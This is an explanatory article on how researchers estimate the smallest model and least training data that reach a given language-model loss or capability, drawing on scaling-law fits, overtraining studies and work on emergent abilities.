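# Finding the smallest model and the least training data that suffice for a given AI capability

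## What it means to find the minimum

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train one by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers while the program works through a large body of text, and the cost of training depends mostly on the amount of numbers and text. For any ability such a model has, one can ask how small the model could have been, and how little text it could have been trained on, and still have that ability. The answer matters to anyone who wants to run a model with that ability on cheap hardware. It also matters to forecasters who predict future abilities from growth in model size and computing power.

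Researchers have measured such minima only for fairly simple targets: how accurately a model predicts text, small artificial tasks such as arithmetic on a limited set of numbers, and, to some extent, grammar. For the broader abilities that forecasts depend on, no published study appears to have fixed a level of performance and then reduced model size and training data until models missed it. Researchers have instead built smaller and smaller models that reach a given level. Each shows that its size is enough, but how much smaller a model could be is unknown.

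### The quantities

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size, N, is the number of parameters. Software splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens used in training. *Loss* is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Because loss depends on how the text is split, researchers often convert it to *bits per byte*, which doesn't depend on the split. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out how each parameter should change. Compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D for a standard dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

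These counts involve choices that matter more as models get smaller. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary table out of N, which also left out the computation in the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a prediction. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this omission understates the computation by roughly 10% in larger models and roughly 90% in the smallest. D is ambiguous too, because training can repeat the same text. Training on a thousand tokens ten times counts as ten thousand tokens of training, but someone who is short of text will care more about the number of distinct tokens, which is still one thousand.

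The *recipe* is everything else about training: the architecture, the choice of text, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and any later fine-tuning. It may include *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), distilling an ensemble, a group of models that pool their predictions, produced a single model one-eighth the size that kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. If a small model needs distillation to reach the capability, its size is sufficient only for someone who already has the larger model.

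### A boundary in two dimensions

To find the minimum for a language model, researchers fix a target performance and lower size and data in steps until the model misses the target. This is similar to titration in chemistry, where a chemist adds a reagent in small measured steps until the solution changes. Suppose a laboratory trains sixteen models, one for each combination of four sizes and four amounts of text, and gives each the same exam. The results below are invented.

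| Parameters | 1 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| 20 million | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 40 million | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| 160 million | fail | pass | pass | pass |

No model with 10 million parameters passes, but one with 20 million does if it is trained on 16 billion tokens. The *size floor*, the size below which no amount of data reaches the target, therefore seems to lie between 10 and 20 million parameters. No model passes on 1 billion tokens, and the largest passes on 2 billion, so the *data floor*, the amount of data below which no size suffices, lies between 1 and 2 billion tokens. Both estimates assume that the grid extends far enough. A model with 10 million parameters might pass on 200 billion tokens, which the laboratory did not try.

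A model with 20 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens misses the target, although 20 million parameters suffice with more data and 2 billion tokens suffice with a larger model. A laboratory that reduced size and data in separate experiments and then combined the two results would therefore have a model that fails. Three cells in the grid are minimal, meaning that one step down in either size or data leads to failure: 20 million parameters with 16 billion tokens, 40 million with 4 billion, and 160 million with 2 billion. With finer steps, they would join into a curve showing the fewest tokens with which a model of each size N reaches the target under a given recipe. The curve rises without limit as N falls towards the size floor, and flattens out at the data floor as N grows.

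Measurements of loss have this general shape. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found diminishing returns whenever they increased only model size or only data. Later work fitted a formula to such curves.

### Four questions that look alike

People who ask for "the minimum" may mean any of four things, and the invented grid gives them different answers.

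| Question | Held fixed | Answer in the invented grid |
|---|---|---|
| What is the least compute for the target? | the target | 40 million parameters, 4 billion tokens (9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations) |
| What is the smallest model? | the target | 20 million parameters, 16 billion tokens (1.92 × 10¹⁸ operations) |
| What is the least data? | the target | 160 million parameters, 2 billion tokens (1.92 × 10¹⁸ operations) |
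| What is the best result for a fixed budget? | compute | with 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, 40 million parameters and 4 billion tokens |

Three cells of the grid require exactly 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The model with 10 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, is too small. The one with 160 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens, had too little training data. Only the model in between passes.

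Most of the well-known work concerns a fixed compute budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to learn how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and training data. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. A model with fewer than 70 billion parameters might still match Gopher, because Chinchilla surpassed it and was sized to make the best use of compute, not to be as small as possible.

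A *compute-optimal* model reaches its loss with the least training compute. A smaller model can match that loss only if it is *overtrained*, meaning trained on more tokens than is compute-optimal, which takes more compute. Harm de Vries, in *Go smol or go home* (2023), used the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate that halving the model's size raises training compute by about 20%, while cutting it to a quarter raises compute by 188%. Kaplan and colleagues' fits imply that a compute-efficient model has 2.7 times as many parameters as one trained nearly to convergence, and reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that overtraining becomes worthwhile once running a model accounts for a large part of its total cost to the developer.

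### What a success proves, and what a failure does not

A *sufficient model* is one that someone has shown to reach the target. Its size is an upper bound on the minimum size, which may be much smaller.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows how loose such bounds can be. The experiment started with a small language model that had 50.33 million parameters and used 399 million tokens in training. Automated search methods, most of them built on AI agents, then tried to improve its training program. Every candidate had to get below 1.05 bits per byte within ten minutes of training on one processor. One contest was to cut parameters, and a separate one was to cut tokens. The best results were 13.20 million parameters and 152 million tokens, from different programs. With the same underlying AI model, six agent-based methods reached between 13.20 and 17.83 million parameters.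 A simpler search, which could adjust preset options but not redesign the program, got no lower than 26.35 million. If that had been the only attempt, about 26 million would have looked like the minimum, and there is no reason to think that 13.20 million is the minimum either. Some of the savings came from storing one block of the network and applying it eight times, which reduces the number of parameters without reducing the number of computational steps.

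To show that a size is *necessary*, researchers would have to rule out every training recipe at smaller sizes. Experiments cannot do that for a language model, and a failed run is only weak evidence, because the model may have been too small or the settings may have been wrong for its size. Porian and colleagues point out that the loss for a given N and D should ideally mean the loss under the best possible architecture and training method, but in practice researchers try a single configuration.

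Kaplan and colleagues concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that it should go equally into size and data. Using over 900 training runs, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement to three causes: the final layer's compute had not been counted, the warmup (the opening phase of training, in which the optimizer's steps gradually get bigger) was too long, and the optimizer settings did not suit every model size. Small models could reach their best stopping point before the warmup ended. Better settings lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only marginally at larger ones, so poor tuning mainly hurt the small models that matter in a search for the minimum.

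The minimum amount of data also depends on what the model has already been trained on. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes twelve models of 20 to 300 million parameters whose training data excluded astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese. When later trained on the missing material, eleven of them closed half of the resulting accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain tokens needed when training from scratch. "The least data for Rust" could therefore mean the amount needed from scratch or the amount needed after other training, and for these eleven models the two differ by a factor of at least thirteen.

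### Five tests of a titration

A study counts as a systematic titration if it fixes its target in advance, varies model size and the amount of training data independently, includes both runs that reach the target and runs that fall short, tunes the training recipe for each combination of size and data, and repeats its runs with different random seeds.

Researchers have to set the target before they see the scores, because the minimum changes with the target, sometimes steeply, and choosing the target afterwards can come close to choosing the minimum. When Chen and colleagues changed the limit for one of their search methods, the smallest model it found had 26.5 million parameters at 1.02 bits per byte, 18.9 million at 1.05 and 0.69 million at 2.0. Tightening the limit by about 3%, from 1.05 to 1.02, required 40% more parameters.

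Filling a grid of model sizes and data amounts requires varying the two independently. *Neurograf v1* (2026) trained five sizes of a Romanian model, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same 131 billion tokens, which was sensible for building a product line but fills only one column of the grid. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) filled a full grid by training every model size on four amounts of data for each way of writing molecules as text. The usual obstacle is compute. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) went up to 320 tokens per parameter for its ten smaller architectures but stopped at 20 for the six larger ones, because completing the grid would have taken ten times the compute of the whole study.

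Finding the minimum requires runs that fail as well as runs that succeed. If the smallest model in a series passes, the boundary lies somewhere below its size, and the series doesn't show how far below.

Tuning can change the minimum amount of data needed as well as the minimum model size. When text is scarce, a large model tends to memorise it. One remedy is weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that the best weight decay for scarce data is 30 times standard practice. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay cut their measure of the penalty from repeating data by about 70%. Kaplan and colleagues did not experiment with such remedies, and warned that improving them could alter their results. Failures at low data may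 therefore be due more to the weight decay setting than to the shortage of text.

The last test is whether the result depends on luck. A *random seed* sets the starting values of the parameters and often the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce very different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers longer than any they had practised on. At many sizes the runs fell into two distinct groups, those that learned to do it and those that didn't. The first successes appeared at sizes well below the one where a typical run succeeds, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the minimum too high. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a similar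 pattern in language models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. On a simple repetition task, some of the small models succeeded while others of the same size never did, but all ten succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. A claim about the smallest model should therefore include how often that model has to succeed.

Even careful work on tiny models can fall short of these tests. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a prime as hours do on a clock. They tested many model sizes, including some too small to learn the task within the allotted training, and ran ten seeds for each combination of size and prime. However, they chose one of their accuracy thresholds, 98% on unseen examples, after noticing that some runs lingered just above it. They also obtained more data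 by choosing a larger prime, which changes the task itself. Their main grid therefore shows how behaviour changes across a family of related tasks, but not how few examples any one of them requires.

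## The smallest model and dataset for a given loss

Researchers have come closest to finding the smallest sufficient model and dataset when the target is a loss. Every training run yields a loss, which changes smoothly as models grow, so a few hundred runs can show how it depends on model size and data together. Researchers can then fit a formula to those runs and solve it for the smallest model, or the least text, that reaches a chosen loss. The results apply only to loss, and two models with equal loss can still differ in what they can do.

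### The sweeps

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) took random samples of a training set, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each. They switched off regularization, which keeps a model from memorising its training data, to find the smallest model able to overfit each sample. For word prediction they used up to 40% of a billion-word corpus and recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. The lowest loss was proportional to D^−0.066, where D is the size of the sample, and the best model size was proportional to D^0.69. With ten times as much text, the loss was therefore about 14% lower and the best model had about five times as many parameters.

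Each point on that loss curve is the lowest loss that any of the model sizes tried could reach with a given amount of text. The curve therefore also shows the least text those networks needed to reach a given loss. The same study found minimum model sizes in speech recognition. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A developer using that design needs more than 1.7 million parameters to get an error rate below the smaller model's plateau, however much audio is available.

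Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, then used the curves to calculate how much data and how large a model would be needed to reach chosen losses. The best word models of the time had a loss of 3.37 nats per word (the nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and the target was 2.48, near estimates of how unpredictable English is. With an exponent of −0.066, cutting the loss by 26% takes about 100 times as much text, or 77 billion words, and the matching model has 23.8 billion parameters. When exponents are this small, slight changes in them change the answer greatly. An exponent of −0.060 would have raised the factor of 100 to about 165. The answer also applied only to recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues soon found that these did worse than transformers, the architecture of most current language models, on words that come late in a passage.

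In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) studied how much data and how large a model are needed for a given level of performance. They trained models at every combination of chosen model and dataset sizes for three text datasets and six image datasets. For WikiText-103, which has about 100 million words, they used six amounts of text, each half the one before, and seven model sizes, each a quarter of the one before. Increasing either data or model size helped until the other became the limit. They modeled the error as the sum of two power laws and a constant, with a correction that makes the error level off at random guessing for very small models and datasets. After fitting this formula to runs with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the text, they predicted the error of the larger WikiText-103 runs with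 an average deviation of 0.5%.

These grids have much of what a titration needs, including runs so small that they learned almost nothing. But Rosenfeld and colleagues deliberately used the same training settings for all runs, so the smallest models may have done worse than they could have. They also tested their formula by predicting large runs from small ones, whereas finding a minimum requires predicting in the other direction.

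Kaplan and colleagues did the same kind of work for transformers, on the ranges given earlier. To study limited data, they trained on fixed subsets of their text and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. D in this part of their work therefore means distinct tokens. Their formula is

L = [(N_c/N)^(p/q) + D_c/D]^q

with p = 0.076, q = 0.103, and two constants, N_c and D_c, that depend on how the text is split into tokens. With unlimited data it reduces to L = (N_c/N)^p, so a target loss 10% lower requires at least four times the parameters. With unlimited size, the same change requires nearly three times the text. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset, about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the text took only 40 parameter updates. It also has no constant term, so on paper a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues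 knew that this could not be right, but they saw no sign of levelling off within their range.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. They also fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each, up to 16 billion parameters. Their corpus was larger than any run needed, so D is both the number of tokens processed and the number of distinct tokens. They fitted a sum like Rosenfeld's, without the correction for random guessing, to the final losses from all the runs. Most later calculations of the smallest sufficient model start from this formula.

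### Solving for the floors

The formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero.

Suppose that text is unlimited. The last term vanishes, and a model reaches the target L exactly when A/N^a equals L − E. Solving for N gives the size floor, and the same argument with unlimited size gives the data floor:

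N_min = (A/(L − E))^(1/a)

D_min = (B/(L − E))^(1/b)

A model exactly at the size floor would need infinitely much text, so any real model has to be somewhat larger.

To compare the floors with the compute-optimal model, consider what it means for N × D to be as small as possible. At that point, raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves both the compute and the loss unchanged. The rise in N cuts the size term by a percent of its value, and the fall in D increases the data term by b percent of its value. The two changes cancel only if a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The size term therefore accounts for a share b/(a+b) of the excess loss L − E, and the data term for the remaining a/(a+b). At the size floor, the size term accounts for all of it. Dividing one by the other gives

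N_min/N_opt = (b/(a+b))^(1/a)

D_min/D_opt = (a/(a+b))^(1/b)

The target loss cancels out, along with A, B and E, so if the formula is right, the smallest model that can reach a given loss is always the same fraction of the compute-optimal model's size.

The fraction depends on the exponents, and the original ones were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original losses from the colours of the dots in a published plot and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their published exponents, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's scale. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and the ratio they used to train Chinchilla.

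| | E | A | a | B | b | Size floor | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 14.6% | 14.0% |

The last two columns apply the ratios above and give each floor as a percentage of the compute-optimal value.

One example is a target loss of 2.5 nats per token, which is well inside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. With the corrected coefficients, the excess loss is 2.5 − 1.8172 = 0.6828. The size floor is (482.01/0.6828)^(1/0.3478), or about 155 million parameters, and the data floor is (2085.43/0.6828)^(1/0.3658), or about 3.4 billion tokens. The compute-optimal model has 1.06 billion parameters and trains on 24 billion tokens. All the combinations below reach a loss of 2.5 under the corrected formula.

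| Size compared with compute-optimal | Parameters | Tokens | Compute compared with optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.6 billion | 6.9 billion | 2.9 times |
| 2 times | 2.1 billion | 13.8 billion | 1.15 times |
| equal | 1.06 billion | 24 billion | 1 |
| 50% | 530 million | 60 billion | 1.26 times |
| 30% | 318 million | 209 billion | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 212 million | 1.7 trillion | 14 times |
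| 15% | 159 million | 1,600 trillion | 10,000 times |

A developer can halve the model's size by using about a quarter more compute, but shrinking it from 20% to 15% of its original size multiplies the compute needed by around 700.

### The "critical model size"

Using the original fit, De Vries proposed a critical model size of about 30% of the compute-optimal size. He described it as the minimum capacity needed for a given loss, below which further shrinking becomes nearly impossible, but he also warned against treating it as a hard threshold. The formula supports his warning. On the original fit, the model can shrink to about 10% of the compute-optimal size before the loss becomes unreachable, and at 30% training takes roughly twice the optimal compute. The required compute rises smoothly as the model shrinks, and De Vries chose a point where it begins to rise quickly. On the corrected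 fit, the compute doubles at a slightly larger model size, about 34% of the optimum.

After the correction, the blog Educating Silicon recalculated how much more data and compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. A model with half the optimal number of parameters needs 2.5 times the tokens and 1.26 times the compute, and one with a fifth needs 77 times the tokens and 15 times the compute. The table above has slightly lower values for a fifth (70 and 14) because it uses exponents with four decimals, while the blog's numbers match exponents rounded to 0.35 and 0.37. Rounding matters much more closer to the floor. At 15% of the optimal size, the blog gets 4 million times the tokens, while the unrounded exponents give about 67,000 times. Both amounts are out of reach, but because rounding alone changes the result by a factor of 60, these calculations can't reliably estimate how much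 data a model near the floor needs.

Developers have little reason to go that far. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss and looked for the model that needs the least compute for training and use combined. To match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and process 10 trillion tokens in use, they found that the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters, 45% as many, and trains on 2.84 times as much data. This reduces total compute by 28%. They used the original coefficients, which make shrinking a model appear to require less extra compute than the corrected ones do.

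Some developers go further. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), while about 20 would be compute-optimal. On the corrected fit, a model trained at that ratio is about 24% of the compute-optimal size for its loss. This is well below de Vries's critical size but some way above the floor.

### Tests with overtrained models

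Hoffmann and colleagues rarely trained models on more than 100 tokens per parameter. That is five times the compute-optimal ratio, and under the corrected fit, a model trained at that ratio is about half the optimal size. The formula's predictions for smaller models, including the critical size and the floor, are extrapolations.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested part of that extrapolation in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. When they held the ratio of tokens to parameters constant and increased compute, the excess loss fell at nearly the same rate whatever the ratio was. Overtrained models had a higher loss than compute-optimal ones with the same compute, but the similar rate of improvement lets researchers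 predict long runs from short ones. They fitted their formula to five small runs, only one of which was overtrained, and accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times the compute of the five small runs.

At 640 tokens per parameter, a model is about 29% of the compute-optimal size for its loss. The experiment therefore supports this kind of formula down to roughly de Vries's critical size. Gadre and colleagues tuned their training settings only at 20 tokens per parameter, so the overtrained models may have done worse than they could have.

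Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters without repeating text. They trained the smallest size on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but limited resources kept the larger sizes to at most 1,000. The loss kept falling in every case, and they found no evidence for a critical model size.

The result from Sardana and colleagues is evidence against a sudden stop in improvement, but it is compatible with a floor on model size. In the formula, the data term keeps shrinking as text is added, so a small model's loss keeps falling, but towards a limit that is above the target. For a model with 150 million parameters, the corrected fit implies that going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.10, and that all further text could lower it by another 0.07. A researcher would therefore expect to see continued improvement at 10,000 tokens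 per parameter, even though the model could never reach a loss of 2.5. Sardana and colleagues used different text and a different architecture, so these amounts are only a rough guide to their models. On the corrected fit, their most extreme ratio corresponds to about 19% of the compute-optimal size, still above the 15% floor.

Sardana and colleagues then fitted the formula to their own runs. Using only the runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, they got exponents of a = 0.08 and b = 0.13. Using all the runs, they got 0.18 and 0.24. By the ratio derived above, the first pair implies a size floor of about 0.2% of the compute-optimal size, and the second implies about 4%, which shows how imprecisely such experiments estimate the floor. The estimate rose because small models had gained less from extra text in the long runs than the short runs suggested. Even the second fit described the longest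 runs of the smallest model badly, and Sardana and colleagues suspect that the formula is too rigid to cover small and large models at once.

The 15% figure is one of several widely differing estimates. It is based on more runs than the 4% figure, but few of those runs involved heavily overtrained models. These experiments establish at most that a model about 30% of the compute-optimal size can match the compute-optimal model's loss with a predictable amount of extra compute, and that smaller models keep improving for as long as anyone has trained them.

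### How firm the numbers are

The floors in actual parameters are even less certain, because they also depend on E. For a loss of 2.5, the original fit gives a minimum size of 93 million parameters and the corrected fit gives 155 million. For a loss of 2.0, they give 1.6 billion and 6.9 billion, although both fits come from the same experiments. N_min depends on the gap between the target loss and E, so as the target approaches E, the same error in E becomes a larger fraction of the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for E, and the gap for a target of 2.0 is only 0.18. The minimum size is therefore hardest to determine for the lowest losses, which are the ones that developers of leading models care about.

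The estimate of the data floor is weak for a different reason. It extrapolates to very large models trained on very little text, and the formula did poorly on the few such runs that exist. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of them out of their fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute, and the researchers could not determine why. The first row of the worked example, with 10.6 billion parameters and 6.9 billion tokens, is already close to that ratio. If the five runs are typical of models trained on so little text, even the largest models need more text than the formula suggests.

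These numbers also apply to only one training recipe. An improvement that lowers A by 10% and changes nothing else lowers the size floor by 26%, because the exponent 1/a is nearly 3. Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures and optimizers lowered the loss at every amount of data but did not change the exponents. If that is generally true, new recipes will keep lowering the size floor, but the floor will stay at about the same fraction of the compute-optimal size.

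Errors of this kind have spread because the formula is convenient. Besiroglu and colleagues list later calculations that used the original coefficients, including some estimates by their own organisation, Epoch AI, of the compute needed for models that could replace human researchers.

### Repeating the text

A smaller model needs much more training text to reach the same loss. On the corrected fit, a model a fifth of the compute-optimal size (9.4 billion parameters) would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach a loss of 2.0, about four times the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. A developer without that much text would have to train on some of it more than once, and the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues does not cover repeated text.

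Kaplan and colleagues measured how much repeating training data raises the loss. They found that this penalty depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct tokens, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much distinct text to keep the penalty the same. With their fixed regularization settings, a model with a billion parameters needs roughly 23 billion distinct tokens to keep the penalty below the difference in loss caused by changing the random seed.

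Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to four times gave nearly the same loss as training on an equal number of fresh tokens. With more repetition, the benefit of extra compute eventually fell to zero. If four passes were always as good as fresh text, the data floor in the worked example would fall from 3.4 billion tokens to about 840 million distinct tokens. That is probably too optimistic, because the floor assumes enormous models, which memorise a small text fastest.

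*Pre-training under infinite compute* comes closest to directly measuring the least data a language model needs to reach a given loss. The researchers trained models on only 200 million distinct tokens. Larger models overfit with the usual settings, but when regularization was tuned to model size, with much stronger weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew. The researchers could therefore extrapolate to the loss that a model of unlimited size would reach on that text. Ensembles lowered this limit to a loss that the baseline recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach, so an estimate of the minimum data based on the baseline alone would have been about five times too high.

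## From loss to capability

Forecasters and developers care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, such as solve school mathematics problems. If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, a researcher could find the loss at which models reach a chosen test score, then solve the loss formula for the smallest model, or the least training text, that reaches that loss. Experiments support the first step when all the models are trained on the same text and tested in the same way. Using different text or a different testing method can greatly change the minimum model size or amount of text.

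### Models with equal loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models from scratch, in six sizes from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens of English and Chinese text. All the models had the same corpus, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). A learning-rate schedule shrinks the optimizer's steps as training goes on, and the researchers set each model's schedule to end with its last token so that they compared finished models. They then gave the models 12 tests, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese, which covered general knowledge, predicting how a scene continues, reading comprehension, working out what pronouns refer to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

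Models with equal loss scored about the same on all 12 tests, whatever their size and amount of training text. Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in three longer training runs. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against training compute, the three sizes fell on separate curves for most tests, so compute predicted scores less well than loss did.

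On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the models in the longer runs scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues use this threshold to derive a minimum model size for a fixed amount of text, with the same algebra as the size floor.

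The loss of 2.2 applies only to their corpus and tokenizer, so using it in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues would be a mistake. At that loss, MMLU scores only begin to rise above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A model needs a lower loss to answer most of the questions correctly.

The study meets some of the five tests of a titration. It varied model size and the amount of data independently, although the grid has gaps and the 6-billion model stopped at 250 billion tokens. Du and colleagues set no target score in advance and instead took the threshold from the curves. On the four hard tests, all 28 models in the grid scored near chance, so the successes come only from the longer runs, which used somewhat different settings. For example, the 1.5-billion model in those runs used half the peak learning rate of the grid models of that size. Within the grid, each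 size used the same learning rate for every amount of text, and each combination was run once, so the results don't show what better tuning or another random seed would have achieved.

Even so, the runs roughly show where models start to beat chance on the hard tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed after 500 billion tokens of training but succeeded before 3 trillion. One with 6 billion parameters failed after 250 billion tokens and succeeded before 3 trillion. The smallest model, with 300 million parameters, failed after 500 billion tokens, but nobody trained it for longer, so the smallest sufficient model could be any size below 1.5 billion parameters.

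Poor tuning could make such a floor look too high. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters to see how much tuning is needed before loss follows a predictable curve. They found no curve when they tried four combinations of settings per scale, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

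Models with equal loss can also differ in ability when they are trained on different text. Lourie and colleagues, drawing on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), report that the match between loss and ability holds across changes in size, settings, architecture and even tokenizer, provided that the data used in pretraining (the main phase of training, before any fine-tuning) stay the same. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), raising the training text from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens improved GSM8K scores only slightly. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of good mathematical text, since most of the additional tokens came from general web pages. The minimum amount of data needed for school mathematics therefore depends heavily on how much of it is mathematical.

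The MMLU threshold varies between recipes too. In *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), one series of models scored 25% after 125 billion tokens, 31% after 250 billion and 36% after 500 billion, while all 28 models that Du and colleagues trained on up to 500 billion tokens stayed near 25%. The comparison is loose because the studies differ in more than their training text. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues measured the effect of the recipe across 92 open models. When they predicted GSM8K scores from size and token count alone, the average error was 6.0 percentage points. Adding details of architecture and data reduced it to 5.1 points, and across all their benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) the error fell by 3% to 28%.

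### Abrupt gains

If an ability appears suddenly as models grow, the failures of small models don't show how much larger a model must be to succeed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if larger models have them and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump comes from how researchers score answers. Under an all-or-nothing score, a model that is steadily improving can look as if it has learned nothing.

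A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. Suppose also that errors are independent and that the chance of an error at each step halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Parameters | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0.00001% |
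| 10 million | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 million | 80% | 10.7% |
| 1 billion | 90% | 34.9% |
| 10 billion | 95% | 59.9% |
| 100 billion | 97.5% | 77.6% |

The middle column improves by the same rule in every row. The last column is the middle column's value raised to the tenth power, and it stays near zero before climbing quickly. The model with 10 million parameters would get about eight of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right, and a researcher would probably conclude that it couldn't do the task.

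The choice of score also changes the minimum. About 5 million parameters are enough to get 50% of steps correct, but getting 50% of final answers correct takes about 3.8 billion, roughly 800 times as many, because each step has to be right 93.3% of the time. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who needs correct answers, however smoothly step accuracy improves. Step accuracy is still useful in a search for the minimum, because it shows how far a failing model is from passing.

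Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, using two scores that can change by small amounts. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also showed no improvement until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. With four equally common answers, a model that ignores the questions scores 1.5 if it always gives option A all the probability, and 0.75 if it divides the probability equally. Only a score below 0.75 is evidence of knowledge, and the models achieved one only after their loss passed the threshold.

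This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams, but Du and colleagues didn't repeat the check on GSM8K, where models have to produce an exact answer after several steps and the calculation above applies most directly. The threshold for school mathematics may therefore be partly a product of the scoring.

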